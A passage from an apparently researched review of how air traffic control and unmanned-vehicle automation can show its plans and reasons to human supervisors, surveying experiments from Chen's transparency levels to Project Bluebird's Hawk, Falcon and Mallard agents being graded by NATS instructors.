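Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, later argued that full transparency makes no sense as a goal. If automation is to save people any mental work, they usually cannot be aware of everything it does and why. The automation's reports should therefore depend on what the supervisor delegated. On this view, someone who called "pass behind, then climb" would mainly need to be told if the automation could no longer carry out the play.

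### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida set out what an interface should show. They combined Lee and See's three bases of trust with Endsley's levels of situation awareness. They also changed the meaning of purpose, one of the three bases, to include the machine's current goal, such as detecting threats along a route, which made the plan an explicit part of the theory.

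The model has three levels. The last column applies them to aircraft A:

| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Get A to 360 by turning it behind B and climbing first to 330 |
| 2 | The reasoning and the constraints behind it | B is level at 340 and its track crosses A's |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, their likelihood and the uncertainty | They should pass safely, but a headwind may delay the second climb |

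Chen and colleagues describe a design for unmanned vehicles that graphically shows the software's reasons for choosing a vehicle. Vehicles that could reach the target sooner have larger icons, and those with suitable equipment have more solid ones. An operator can see at a glance, for example, that the software passed over the nearest vehicle because that vehicle lacked the right equipment.

Unlike Endsley's, these levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people should trust a system less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. A transparent interface succeeds if people accept the machine's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones.

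### Choosing between two plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model this way. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants also received messages about the commander's intent and the latest intelligence. In three of every eight missions, this outside information made plan A the wrong choice.

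Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the basic plan. The middle level added text and a graphic that explained the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. The highest level also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect speed.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department, reports the rates of correct decisions:

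| What participants saw | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Plan A, the recommended plan, was right five times out of eight, so someone who always accepted it would have been correct 62.5 per cent of the time. Participants who saw only the basic plan did little better, choosing correctly about 68 per cent of the time. The figures for the other two conditions were about 80 and 86 per cent. (The percentages for the basic plan are calculated from the improvements that Bhaskara gives.)

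Adding reasons made participants better at accepting good plans and at rejecting bad ones. Adding uncertainty made them better at rejecting bad plans but made no significant difference to accepting good ones. Neither response time nor workload differed significantly between the levels.

The trust results are harder to interpret. Participants rated their trust in the agent's decisions higher with the fullest display than with the basic plan, although the agent was wrong equally often in both. Their trust in how the agent analysed information did not change. Participants' decisions are better evidence of calibration than their ratings, because calibrated trust means accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones, which the ratings do not measure.

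The participants' task resembled the one the MITRE researchers proposed for air traffic controllers, which was to judge the automation's proposal using information it lacked. Knowing the agent's reasons could help them see what it had overlooked. But they judged each plan before it began, and the experiment did not test whether they could follow the plan as it unfolded or say what would change it. It also had no condition without a plan, and compared only a plan alone with a plan accompanied by additional information.

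### When more information did not help

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of this kind, including Mercado and colleagues'. Reasons generally helped people perform better, but information beyond that had mixed effects.

In one study by Julia Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. When the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations. When it also said how old that information was, the advantage disappeared. This detail was relevant, but it seems to have made the recommendations more ambiguous. Participants were least likely to accept a wrong recommendation when the agent gave only reasons, but they also trusted it least then, so trust ratings would have been a poor basis for choosing the display.

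In another of Wright's studies, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers with a robot. Those who saw predictions as well as reasons used more fuel, but not more battery power, than those who saw only reasons. Participants spent longer at each checkpoint when they had reasons or predictions, so Mercado and colleagues' finding of no delay may not hold for other tasks.

The most direct test of understanding in Bhaskara's review was a 2016 experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, in which participants monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. When the robot met an obstacle, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked about the robot's status, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicted. Participants who saw both the robot's reasons and its predicted outcomes answered questions about its reasoning better than those who saw only the reasons. They also did best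 on questions about outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays.

The predicted outcomes may have helped participants understand the reasons, which would fit the idea that an action is easier to understand when you know its expected result. However, the questions about outcomes partly tested whether participants had read the predictions on the display, much as the new MD-11 annunciator gave pilots answers to the quiz. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study by the same group, found no benefit to situation awareness.

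Results on trust and ease of use also vary. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues found that participants who received more information reported more trust in a robot. The researchers took this as evidence that trust was appropriately calibrated, but higher ratings alone cannot establish that. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that adding information about uncertainty did not increase trust further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for unmanned vehicles, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, although performance improved.

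Bhaskara points out that the theory behind these displays assumes that information gives operators a more accurate mental model, which improves their trust and then their decisions. None of the five studies directly tested whether mental models had improved, and only Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness. In *The more you know*, a 2019 study of trust in automated driving, Kraus and colleagues still described research on how trust becomes calibrated as rather scarce.

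### NASA's diversion recommender

NASA tried a combination of transparency and delegation with experienced aviation staff. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, describe a 2017 test in which four airline dispatchers and two pilots each monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft from a ground station. When an aircraft had to divert because of bad weather, a fault or a sick passenger, the participants used software that ranked the possible airports.

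Each participant trained for about three and a half hours and then completed two 50-minute scenarios, one with a standard version of the station and one with an enhanced version. In both versions, the operator selected a play for the type of problem. The enhanced version added an electronic checklist that divided the work between the operator and the automation. It also showed how each airport scored on factors such as distance, weather and medical facilities, and the weight given to each factor. Operators could change the weights and ask for a new ranking of the airports.

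In one example, the software recommended Cheyenne for a medical emergency although Denver was closer. The table showed that Cheyenne had a trauma centre 3 nautical miles from the airport, while Denver's was further from its airport. An operator who thought reaching an airport quickly mattered more could change the weights.

All six participants preferred the enhanced station. On average, they rated their confidence that they had chosen appropriate airports at 7.8 out of 9, compared with 6.3 for the standard version. Their confidence in the software's recommendations rose from 5.3 to 6.7, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. Their willingness to rely on a recommendation without hesitation barely changed. One participant thought the software still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

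These ratings show that participants liked the enhanced station, but they don't show that participants made better diversions with it. The test also cannot show which feature participants liked, because the table, the adjustable weights and the electronic checklist were all tested together. Even the standard version displayed some reasons for each recommendation, so the test did not compare a system with explanations to one without them.

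### Separating the plan from other information

None of these experiments separates the effect of showing a plan from the effect of showing more information. Mercado and colleagues gave everyone the plan. Selkowitz and colleagues added predictions to a display that already included reasons, so people who saw the predictions also saw more information. NASA changed the information and the controls at the same time.

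A fairer comparison would give two groups equally detailed and accurate displays. For the crossing aircraft, one group might see the next two clearances and what would trigger them, while the other saw the aircraft's speeds, climb rates and distances. Researchers would ask both groups what the automation would do next, and test whether they stepped in when it was wrong and left it alone when it was right. They would also have to check whether participants would have chosen the same plan themselves, since people who understand a plan may accept it only because they agree with it.

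## What controllers need to see to find faults and take over, 2017 to 2025

Controllers can ignore advice they do not understand, but they have limited time to veto software that acts by itself. The European research programme SESAR expects air traffic control to move gradually from advice to automatic action, according to *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022). Software would take over analysing information first, then choosing actions, and finally carrying them out.

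Controllers who supervise such software have to notice when its data are wrong and take over when it fails. Several researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have studied what would help them do both.

### Showing the limits on any safe solution

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design in 1992 for industrial process control. The designer works out the physical laws and other limits that govern the work and shows them on the screen. An operator who can see these limits can judge any proposal against them without knowing who made it or why.

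*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) used an air traffic control display of this kind, called the solution space diagram. When a controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it, marking its slowest and fastest speeds, and an arrow shows its current heading and speed. Each nearby aircraft adds a triangle to the ring. If the tip of the arrow lies inside a triangle, the two aircraft will come within 5 nautical miles of each other unless one of them changes course or speed.

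The width of a triangle comes from simple geometry. Two aircraft at the same level will pass too close if one is moving, relative to the other, in a direction within an angle α of the line between them:

sin α = 5 / d

Here d is the distance between the two aircraft in nautical miles. At 10 miles α is 30 degrees, so the triangle is 60 degrees wide, but at 40 miles it is about 14 degrees wide. The display then shifts the triangle by the other aircraft's velocity so the controller can compare it directly with the arrow. A wide triangle means the other aircraft is near, which helps the controller see which conflicts are urgent.

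Suppose the automation proposes a right turn. The controller can see that the new arrow would lie outside every triangle, and perhaps also that a smaller left turn would be enough. They can judge the turn without knowing how the software chose it.

This goes beyond checking that a clearance is legal, but it covers only one step of a plan. The version that Borst and colleagues tested dealt with headings and speeds at a single flight level. In the crossing example, it could show that turning aircraft A behind B was safe, but not that two climbs would follow or what would trigger them.

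Such a display can also show the automation's reasons. *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* describes an ecological display for rerouting aircraft that also shows the constraints guiding a path-planning algorithm. One version starts with the system's goal and then adds the physical implications, and the other reverses the order.

### Sixteen people look for a false position

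Bad data can make a dangerous turn look safe on an ecological display. Radar measures where an aircraft is, but a solution space diagram also needs data that the aircraft itself broadcasts. Borst and colleagues simulated a fault in which one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, an error that earlier field studies had found in real traffic. The diagram then drew that aircraft's triangle in the wrong place, which could leave a gap that looked safe but led to a loss of separation.

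A careful observer can tell which aircraft causes each triangle because the triangle points roughly towards it. The researchers tested whether making this link explicit would help. With the added feature, clicking on a triangle highlighted its aircraft, and moving the cursor over an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft who already knew the diagram, and none had worked as a controller. Half had the explicit links, but all had the diagram, so the experiment cannot show whether the diagram is better than an ordinary radar screen.

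Participants watched about 11 aircraft at a time, all at the same level, in a simulation running at three times normal speed. The automation gave advice four times in each measured run, proposing either a way round a conflict or a turn towards an aircraft's exit point. Participants could accept or reject the advice, and if they did neither within 30 seconds, the automation would carry it out. Each person completed four measured runs, covering simple and complex traffic with and without the fault. In the runs with a fault, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong.

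Participants thought aloud as they worked. The researchers counted a fault as correctly diagnosed only if the participant identified the aircraft and explained what was wrong with its position.

| What the researchers measured | Difference with explicit links |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | More in complex traffic, no significant difference in simple traffic |
| Rejections of wrong advice | More, but not significantly |
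| Time taken to respond | Longer in simple traffic with a fault |
| Number of diagrams opened | More in simple traffic with a fault |
| Workload | No significant difference |
| Manual commands | Fewer, but not significantly |

The improvement in diagnosis is the main evidence that the links helped, and it is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested many other measures on two groups of eight. The participants also knew that position errors could occur and had seen two in training, so supervisors who did not expect a fault might have done worse.

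People who diagnosed the fault did not reliably reject the advice it had corrupted. Participants often accepted wrong advice, and one person in each group accepted all of it. Only three people rejected all or nearly all of it. Two of them had the explicit links and had worked out the most efficient way to use them, which was to click the triangles near the proposed course first and then check the aircraft they highlighted. One other participant also found this method. The researchers had deliberately not taught it, so training might have made the links more useful.

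### Whether the links made people override good advice

Borst and colleagues also report that the explicit links seemed to encourage participants to take control from the automation, whether or not there was a fault. Both groups still accepted most of the good advice.

Many participants accepted the advice and then changed it. The simulator let them control an aircraft by hand only after the automation had given advice about it, whether they accepted or rejected that advice. Some therefore used the buttons just to get control. The accept button was above the reject button, which may have made it more convenient.

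Participants gave about 55 per cent more commands than necessary in runs without a fault, and about 20 per cent more in runs with one. But the group with explicit links gave fewer commands in total than the other group, so the count does not show that the links caused the extra intervention.

The evidence that they did comes from what the researchers saw and heard participants doing. Only six of the 16 followed the expected strategy of checking the advice before deciding. The other ten tried to gain control as soon as they could. Judging by the participant numbers, these ten were probably six of the eight people with explicit links and four of the eight without. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

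The simulator's rules make the result harder to apply to real supervision. After solving a conflict, the automation did not return the aircraft to its route, so participants had to take over at some point even if they agreed with the advice. They also could not solve a conflict by moving a different aircraft unless the automation had already given advice about it. Some responded by deliberately steering an aircraft towards a distant conflict and resolving that later.

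Borst and colleagues suggest that people may have resisted giving up authority, or that the advice, which was the same for everyone, did not suit how each person liked to work. They also point out that a display showing every safe option helps people judge the automation's choice but also shows them alternatives they may prefer. Switching to one of those alternatives may do no harm in light traffic, but in a busy sector it could disrupt a plan that depended on the original clearance.

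### Questions to keep a supervisor ready

Supervisors who stop watching reliable automation closely have a lot to work out when it fails. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tried to prevent this by asking people questions while they watched a fully automated sector.

Participants saw a yes-or-no question in a window beside the radar screen roughly every 100 seconds and had 30 seconds to answer. In some runs the questions were about perceiving and understanding the traffic, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type or would enter the sector within a few minutes. In other runs they were about understanding and projection, such as whether an aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a further conflict with a third.

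The eight participants were again Delft students and staff, not controllers. Each received both sets of questions. With each set, the automation failed once after seven minutes of supervision and once after 29. An alarm announced each failure. The automation and the questions then stopped, and the participant had to control about a dozen aircraft by hand, with four conflicts still to come.

The participants' workload rose sharply when they took over, but it rose less when they had been answering the questions about projection, especially after the longer period of supervision. Participants took longer to answer these questions but were no less accurate. The scores are a poor measure of awareness, however, because participants found some of the projection questions unclear and guessed.

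No aircraft lost separation in any of the runs. The type of question made no significant difference to how far apart the aircraft stayed, how long conflict alerts lasted, or how many commands people gave. With only eight participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on any of these.

Every run included questions of one type or the other, so the experiment suggests that thinking ahead prepares people better than checking details does. It does not show whether being asked questions is better than being left alone. It also did not test whether people would notice a failure on their own, because the alarm alerted them.

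The questions were mostly about the traffic and did not reveal the automation's plan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their tool did not help people understand the automation, distracted them, and gave them no practice at manual control. They thought it might be more useful in training, where it could direct students' attention while the automation demonstrated how to handle the traffic.

### Sharing a sector at Maastricht

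Another way to keep controllers in practice is to leave them some of the traffic. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for European air traffic management, runs a control centre at Maastricht that handles aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. De Rooij and colleagues describe a concept for this airspace in which software takes complete charge of simple flights while the controller directs the rest. The controller remains responsible for every flight and can take back any of them.

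The software would need to handle some flights that require instructions, not just those that could cross the sector without any. In the 1990s, researchers had suggested separating out the flights that need no instructions, but this saved little work because controllers already paid those flights little attention.

The difficulty comes when an aircraft under the software's control conflicts with one under the controller's. In an earlier simulation, six controllers seemed to pay less attention to flights they had delegated. The researchers inferred that the controllers had dropped these flights from their mental picture, which would make such mixed conflicts harder to detect and solve.

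Suppose the software is handling aircraft A and the controller is handling aircraft B. A controller who has stopped thinking about A might turn B onto a shorter route without realising that this delays A's climb through B's level. The screen shows A's position and current clearance, but to foresee the delay the controller also needs to know what A will do next.

De Rooij and colleagues consider three ways to handle a mixed conflict. The controller could solve it, the software could propose a solution, or the software could steer its own aircraft around the controller's. The last option saves the controller work but may produce a poorer solution, because the software can redirect only one of the two aircraft. They also expect software to need less explanation if it follows simple rules similar to those controllers use.

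*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a Delft thesis, compared two ways of dividing flights between controllers and software. Controllers preferred dividing them by their interactions with other traffic, which was also slightly more efficient than dividing them by traffic flow. The thesis recommends that the software be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighbouring sectors. This should reduce mixed conflicts, in which one flight is handled by the controller and the other by the software, and presumably make it easier for a controller to guess what the software will do.

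Interfaces for shared control can also show more of what the software is doing. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* describes an extra screen for supervising a digital controller called DIRC. The screen lists the aircraft DIRC controls and the commands it has issued, and has an area for DIRC's requests for approval and for handing aircraft over. The command list helps controllers monitor DIRC's actions, and the requests show some of its planned actions in advance.

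### Fifteen controllers read the automation's plans

Vaiopoulos (2023) tried to explain plans more directly in a master's thesis, *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*. The design added pictures and interactive features to a radar display to explain how automated agents were controlling the traffic. Fifteen working controllers from Maastricht tried a prototype.

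Vaiopoulos found that the explanations let the controllers understand the agents' plans and the reasoning behind them. This finding is more relevant to real operations than the two simulator experiments, because working controllers know the traffic far better than Delft students do.

But the traffic in the test did not move, so controllers did not have to keep track of the plan while handling other aircraft, or notice that an agent had changed it. The test could show that controllers understood a plan when they studied it, but not that they would detect a bad one in time or take over more smoothly. Vaiopoulos recommended simplifying parts of the design and testing the interface next with live traffic.

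The controllers' ratings of the interface also correlated with their attitudes to new technology. Controllers who are keen on new tools may rate any prototype highly, so the ratings are weak evidence that this one was good. The correlation does not cast the same doubt on whether controllers understood the plans, which is separate from whether they liked the display.

A European project called TAPAS did use moving traffic. *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes a week of real-time simulations in Madrid with Spanish controllers, trainers and industry representatives. They tried two prototypes that explained an AI system's decisions, one for managing traffic flow and the other for detecting and resolving conflicts.

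The project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, compared the explanations to those a chess player might need. Some moves are obvious and others need a lot of explanation, but beyond a certain point an explanation is too complex to be useful and users have to trust the underlying logic. Cordero also reported "impressive user acceptance", but acceptance alone does not show that controllers could tell the system's right decisions from its wrong ones.

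### Asking for help before the automation runs out of options

In the prompts experiment, people took over everything at once when an alarm sounded. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that automation present a specific question earlier, while it still has a safe alternative. Their design builds on Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework, a method for charting what people and machines perceive, decide and do over time. The framework assigns each step to one of six levels.

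In their example, two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are on crossing tracks at the same altitude. The automation's best solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would take it closer to the next sector than the rules allow. A left turn would be within the rules but take longer.

| Level | What it concerns | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | The overall situation | Keeping this sector's traffic safe and efficient |
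| 5. Effects | Goals | Keeping aircraft apart with little delay |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs between goals | Whether a shorter route justifies an exception to the border rule |
| 3. Generic | Plans | Turning SAS123 right or left |
| 2. Implementations | Carrying out the plan | Changing the route of SAS123 |
| 1. Physical | Objects and their state | The aircraft's positions on the radar screen |

In Nylin and colleagues' design, the controller sets goals and coordinates with other sectors. The automation would ask whether SAS123 may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the next sector than normally allowed, and add that it has detected no conflicting traffic there. The controller then only has to decide whether to ask the neighbouring controller for permission. If the automation instead asked whether to turn SAS123 left or right, the controller would have to study the traffic and work out what each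 turn would achieve, much as they would without the automation.

The automation also chooses when to ask. It calculates the latest moment an answer would still be useful and always asks early enough to leave the controller a fixed minimum time to think. It avoids asking too early, because the problem might disappear or the forecast might change. Within these limits, it tracks the controller's eye movements and use of the system to find a convenient moment. If it finds none, or the controller does not reply, it turns SAS123 left.

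A missed question therefore adds only a few miles to the flight. Nylin and colleagues intend the method only for situations like this, where a safe alternative remains. They leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems. The method also requires the automation to detect that it has reached a limit. In the 2017 experiment, software working from the false position would have detected no problem and so would not have requested help.

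They conclude that, with their design, controllers don't need to monitor the automation to be able to take over. This follows from their model of the work, which did not include such monitoring. They developed the idea with a scripted scenario in a traffic simulator and did not test it on controllers. Asking about goals should save time, but it also means a controller could approve an exception without knowing the rest of the plan. If the automation then failed, that controller might be less prepared to take over than one who had studied the details.

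### ARGOS and the European rules

EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* says that the existing tools at the Maastricht control centre only detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL is developing ARGOS to show the controller the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as at night.

Showing the whole set of solutions is the same basic idea as the solution space diagram, and it may create the same dilemma. Controllers could check a proposal against the alternatives, but they might also spend time improving a solution that was already good enough.

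Night traffic is probably a sensible place to begin if it is light, because conflicts should be fewer and simpler, but a supervisor may also have the least to do then. In the presentation *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, says the aim is for controllers to concentrate on challenging work and leave routine work to the machine. The slides also mention boredom and intensive training to maintain competence, apparently as lessons from the pandemic, when there was much less traffic.

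Hendrickx's presentation shows version 2.19 of the prototype. EUROCONTROL was still working on the interface in 2026. Its *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids, due by 22 June, to supply a programmer for ARGOS. EUROCONTROL asked for experience with large operational systems and recognised software safety standards. This suggests that it wants ARGOS to become more than a research prototype, but does not show how close ARGOS is to use.

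How much such a system has to explain may depend on how much it does alone. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, divides AI systems that affect decisions into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can decide and act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. ARGOS would probably be at Level 1 when it proposes solutions and at Level 2 when it carries them out with a controller watching.

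The second issue of EASA's guidance on AI, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA treats explanations for people using a system in operation as a matter of human factors, and explanations needed during development and after operations as part of AI assurance. An engineer investigating why ARGOS turned an aircraft might want to know how the software compared hundreds of possible routes, but the controller on duty would be better served by knowing what the turn was for and what would come next, in time to act.

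A proposed third issue of EASA's guidance extends it to Level 3. It also covers symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning could make explanation harder because nobody wrote down the rules the software follows. At Level 3, there may be nobody to read an explanation as the system acts, so a record that lets investigators reconstruct its plan may matter more.

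EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which covers human factors and ethics as well as technical assurance, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends its specifications to be a common basis for trustworthy AI across aviation.

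## Air traffic controllers judging AI agents by their plans, 2025 to 2026

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, is testing whether software agents can control a whole sector of simulated air traffic. Its partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. NATS says more than 40 experts work on the project. In 2025 and 2026, the researchers had controllers and their instructors judge the agents, including how well the agents planned.

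The agents work in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that it draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It also varies how fast aircraft climb and descend, because real aircraft are hard to predict exactly. A controller can watch an agent run a sector, take over individual aircraft and replay the session afterwards. The controller can also inspect the agent's planned manoeuvres if the agent supplies them, but some agents have none to supply.

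The magazine Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment that would give an agent real-time information about aircraft. Pepper and colleagues still consider certified use in live operations a significant long-term challenge.

### How Hawk, Falcon and Mallard choose clearances

Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, reading training materials and discussing practice exercises with instructors. It works through a decision tree with two sets of rules. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and the others are meant to shorten each aircraft's route and the time it spends below its cruising level. Hawk plans only the next clearance.

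Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector, as a series of waypoints with a flight level at each. An optimisation algorithm adjusts these paths to solve roughly this problem:

minimise the inefficiency of all the paths together, provided that every pair of aircraft stays separated and every aircraft leaves the sector as agreed

The algorithm generates a batch of slightly different solutions at random, scores them, and generates the next batch around the best ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon searches for its most efficient path, identifies the aircraft that constrain it and the aircraft that constrain those, and optimises the whole group together. For example, if A enters and has to avoid B, which has to avoid C, Falcon may change C's path because of A, even if A and C never come near each other. A supervisor watching only C would find the change hard to explain.

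Mallard, whose notation for plans appeared earlier, is designed for a future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided routes. Each route has an extra lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Aircraft stay within 1 mile of their lane, so two aircraft in opposite outer lanes are always at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 miles apart, exactly the separation minimum. Mallard can therefore choose from a few lanes and flight levels instead of every possible heading.

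Kent and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats every few seconds:

1. Mallard gives every aircraft in the sector, or due within 15 minutes, the most efficient plan it could follow if there were no conflicts.
2. It simulates the next hour, allowing for different winds and slow responses from pilots. It also simulates what would happen if the radio failed and the aircraft received no further instructions for 15 minutes.
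3. It takes the earliest predicted conflict and classifies it by how the two aircraft are moving vertically, the angle between their tracks and their relative speed. It then tries standard solutions for that class in order of priority, and simulates the sector again after each one.
4. Once it finds a safe plan for the whole sector, it issues each clearance when that clearance's trigger condition becomes true.

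Mallard backs up after three successive changes, so a search with five solutions to try at each stage would involve at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of three changes. If none works, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

Mallard accepts the first safe plan it finds, so a more efficient one may exist, but the plan is likely to be fairly simple because the search tries the preferred solutions first. Once Mallard moves an aircraft to the right to avoid a conflict, it cannot move that aircraft back to the left until the conflict has passed. Kent and colleagues added this restriction to stop the search from switching back and forth between solutions, but it should also make Mallard's plans steadier and easier for a person to follow.

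### One display for training and another for duty

Kent and colleagues propose two ways of showing controllers what Mallard is doing. One is a detailed display for training and for reviewing the agent's work. It would show each aircraft's chain of triggers, actions and completion conditions, along with a timeline linking each conflict to its class, the solution Mallard chose and the resulting changes to the plan. Controllers could move along the timeline to replay the decision.

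Controllers on duty would see less. Their display would show each aircraft's proposed path, the points where Mallard expects to issue clearances, the clearances ready to send, and any conflicts with suggested solutions. Controllers could request the reasons, but Kent and colleagues think always showing them would be an unnecessary burden.

This division seems sensible, but controllers who have to ask for the reasons may not realise when they need them. That could matter, because participants in the earlier experiment with unmanned vehicles rejected more of the wrong recommendations when they saw reasons as well as the plan. Even the simpler display could be crowded in a busy sector, since it shows a path for every aircraft.

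The researchers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested how well they work for controllers. They have walked UK controllers and instructors through Mallard's logic and some example scenarios. The controllers said the logic broadly matched familiar ways of reasoning and suggested changes to the order of solutions. This is encouraging, but following an explanation from the developers is easier than working out what an agent is doing in live traffic. Mallard had run only a few of the training scenarios and had not taken the exam the researchers gave Hawk and Falcon.

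### An exam written for trainee controllers

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course. They attend classes and work through about 30 practice exercises on a simulator, set in a fictional sector called Medway, then take exams on exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt this course for software.

Instructors grade trainees on six competencies. Carvell and colleagues kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed). They left out radio communication and "human factors", which includes how well a trainee recovers from a mistake.

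In January 2025 Hawk and Falcon each controlled three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report, and graded each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered the reports together and decided whether the agent was satisfactory in each competency. The exam has no fixed pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. A candidate is unlikely to fail because of a small, isolated error but may fail because of a pattern of errors.

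Hawk took the exam again in August 2025, after its developers had revised its rules. Carvell and colleagues report whether the assessor found each attempt satisfactory:

| Attempt | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed. In their comments on safety, the assessors reported no loss of separation, but neither agent consistently met NATS's stricter standard, which requires aircraft to stay separated without further instructions. Falcon fell short in several situations. For Hawk, the assessors listed six such failures and one unsafe clearance.

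Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk for controlling in the individual runs. Hawk's rules came partly from experts, so its techniques looked more familiar, whereas Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

A 2025 article published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, attributes one agent's problems in the first trials to a lack of processing power, not to its method. The agent was presumably Falcon, because the article says the developers did not intend to redesign it, whereas they did revise Hawk's logic. If so, Falcon's grades partly reflect how fast its code ran.

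### How far instructors agreed

Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors would grade the same performance in the same way. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, which lasted about half an hour and were performed by either agents or human trainees.

They report two main measures of agreement. Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over pairs of instructors, was 0.59. Kendall's W, which compares all the instructors at once, was 0.64. Perfect agreement would give 1 on either measure. The second figure adds little to the first, because for m instructors who grade the same runs the two are related by a formula:

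average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives 0.58.

Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the grades at random, so chance does not explain it. Instructors were also about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, although they could have found the software's unfamiliar style harder to grade. But with a correlation of 0.59, two instructors could still disagree about a run, and each agent's overall grades came from only three runs.

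Carvell and colleagues refer to three exam exercises in total, so Hawk was apparently tested on the same ones in August as in January. The developers revised Hawk after reading the assessors' comments on its first attempt. Hawk may therefore have improved more on these exercises than it would have on new ones, even if the developers never saw the exercises.

### Credit for planning without a plan

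In January the assessor thought Hawk had short-term plans for conflicts, but "it was not always evident that the bigger picture was taken into account". The developers then changed the rules so that Hawk identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August the assessor wrote that "forward planning was taking place". The assessor cited aircraft that Hawk had positioned early so that they could climb or descend later, and others that it had kept at a safe initial level until it confirmed that the next level was safe.

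This is puzzling, because Procter and colleagues report that Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance. But an agent without a plan can behave as if it had one. Three simple rules, for example, could turn aircraft A behind B, climb it to flight level 330 and later climb it to 360:

- If a climbing aircraft is going to conflict with another, turn it behind the other aircraft.
- Clear each aircraft to the highest level that is safe now.
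- Check again at the next radar update.

These rules show how this can happen, though they are not Hawk's actual rules. When A levels off at 330, nothing in the software represents the second climb. A climbs again later because the second rule gives a different result once A and B have passed each other.

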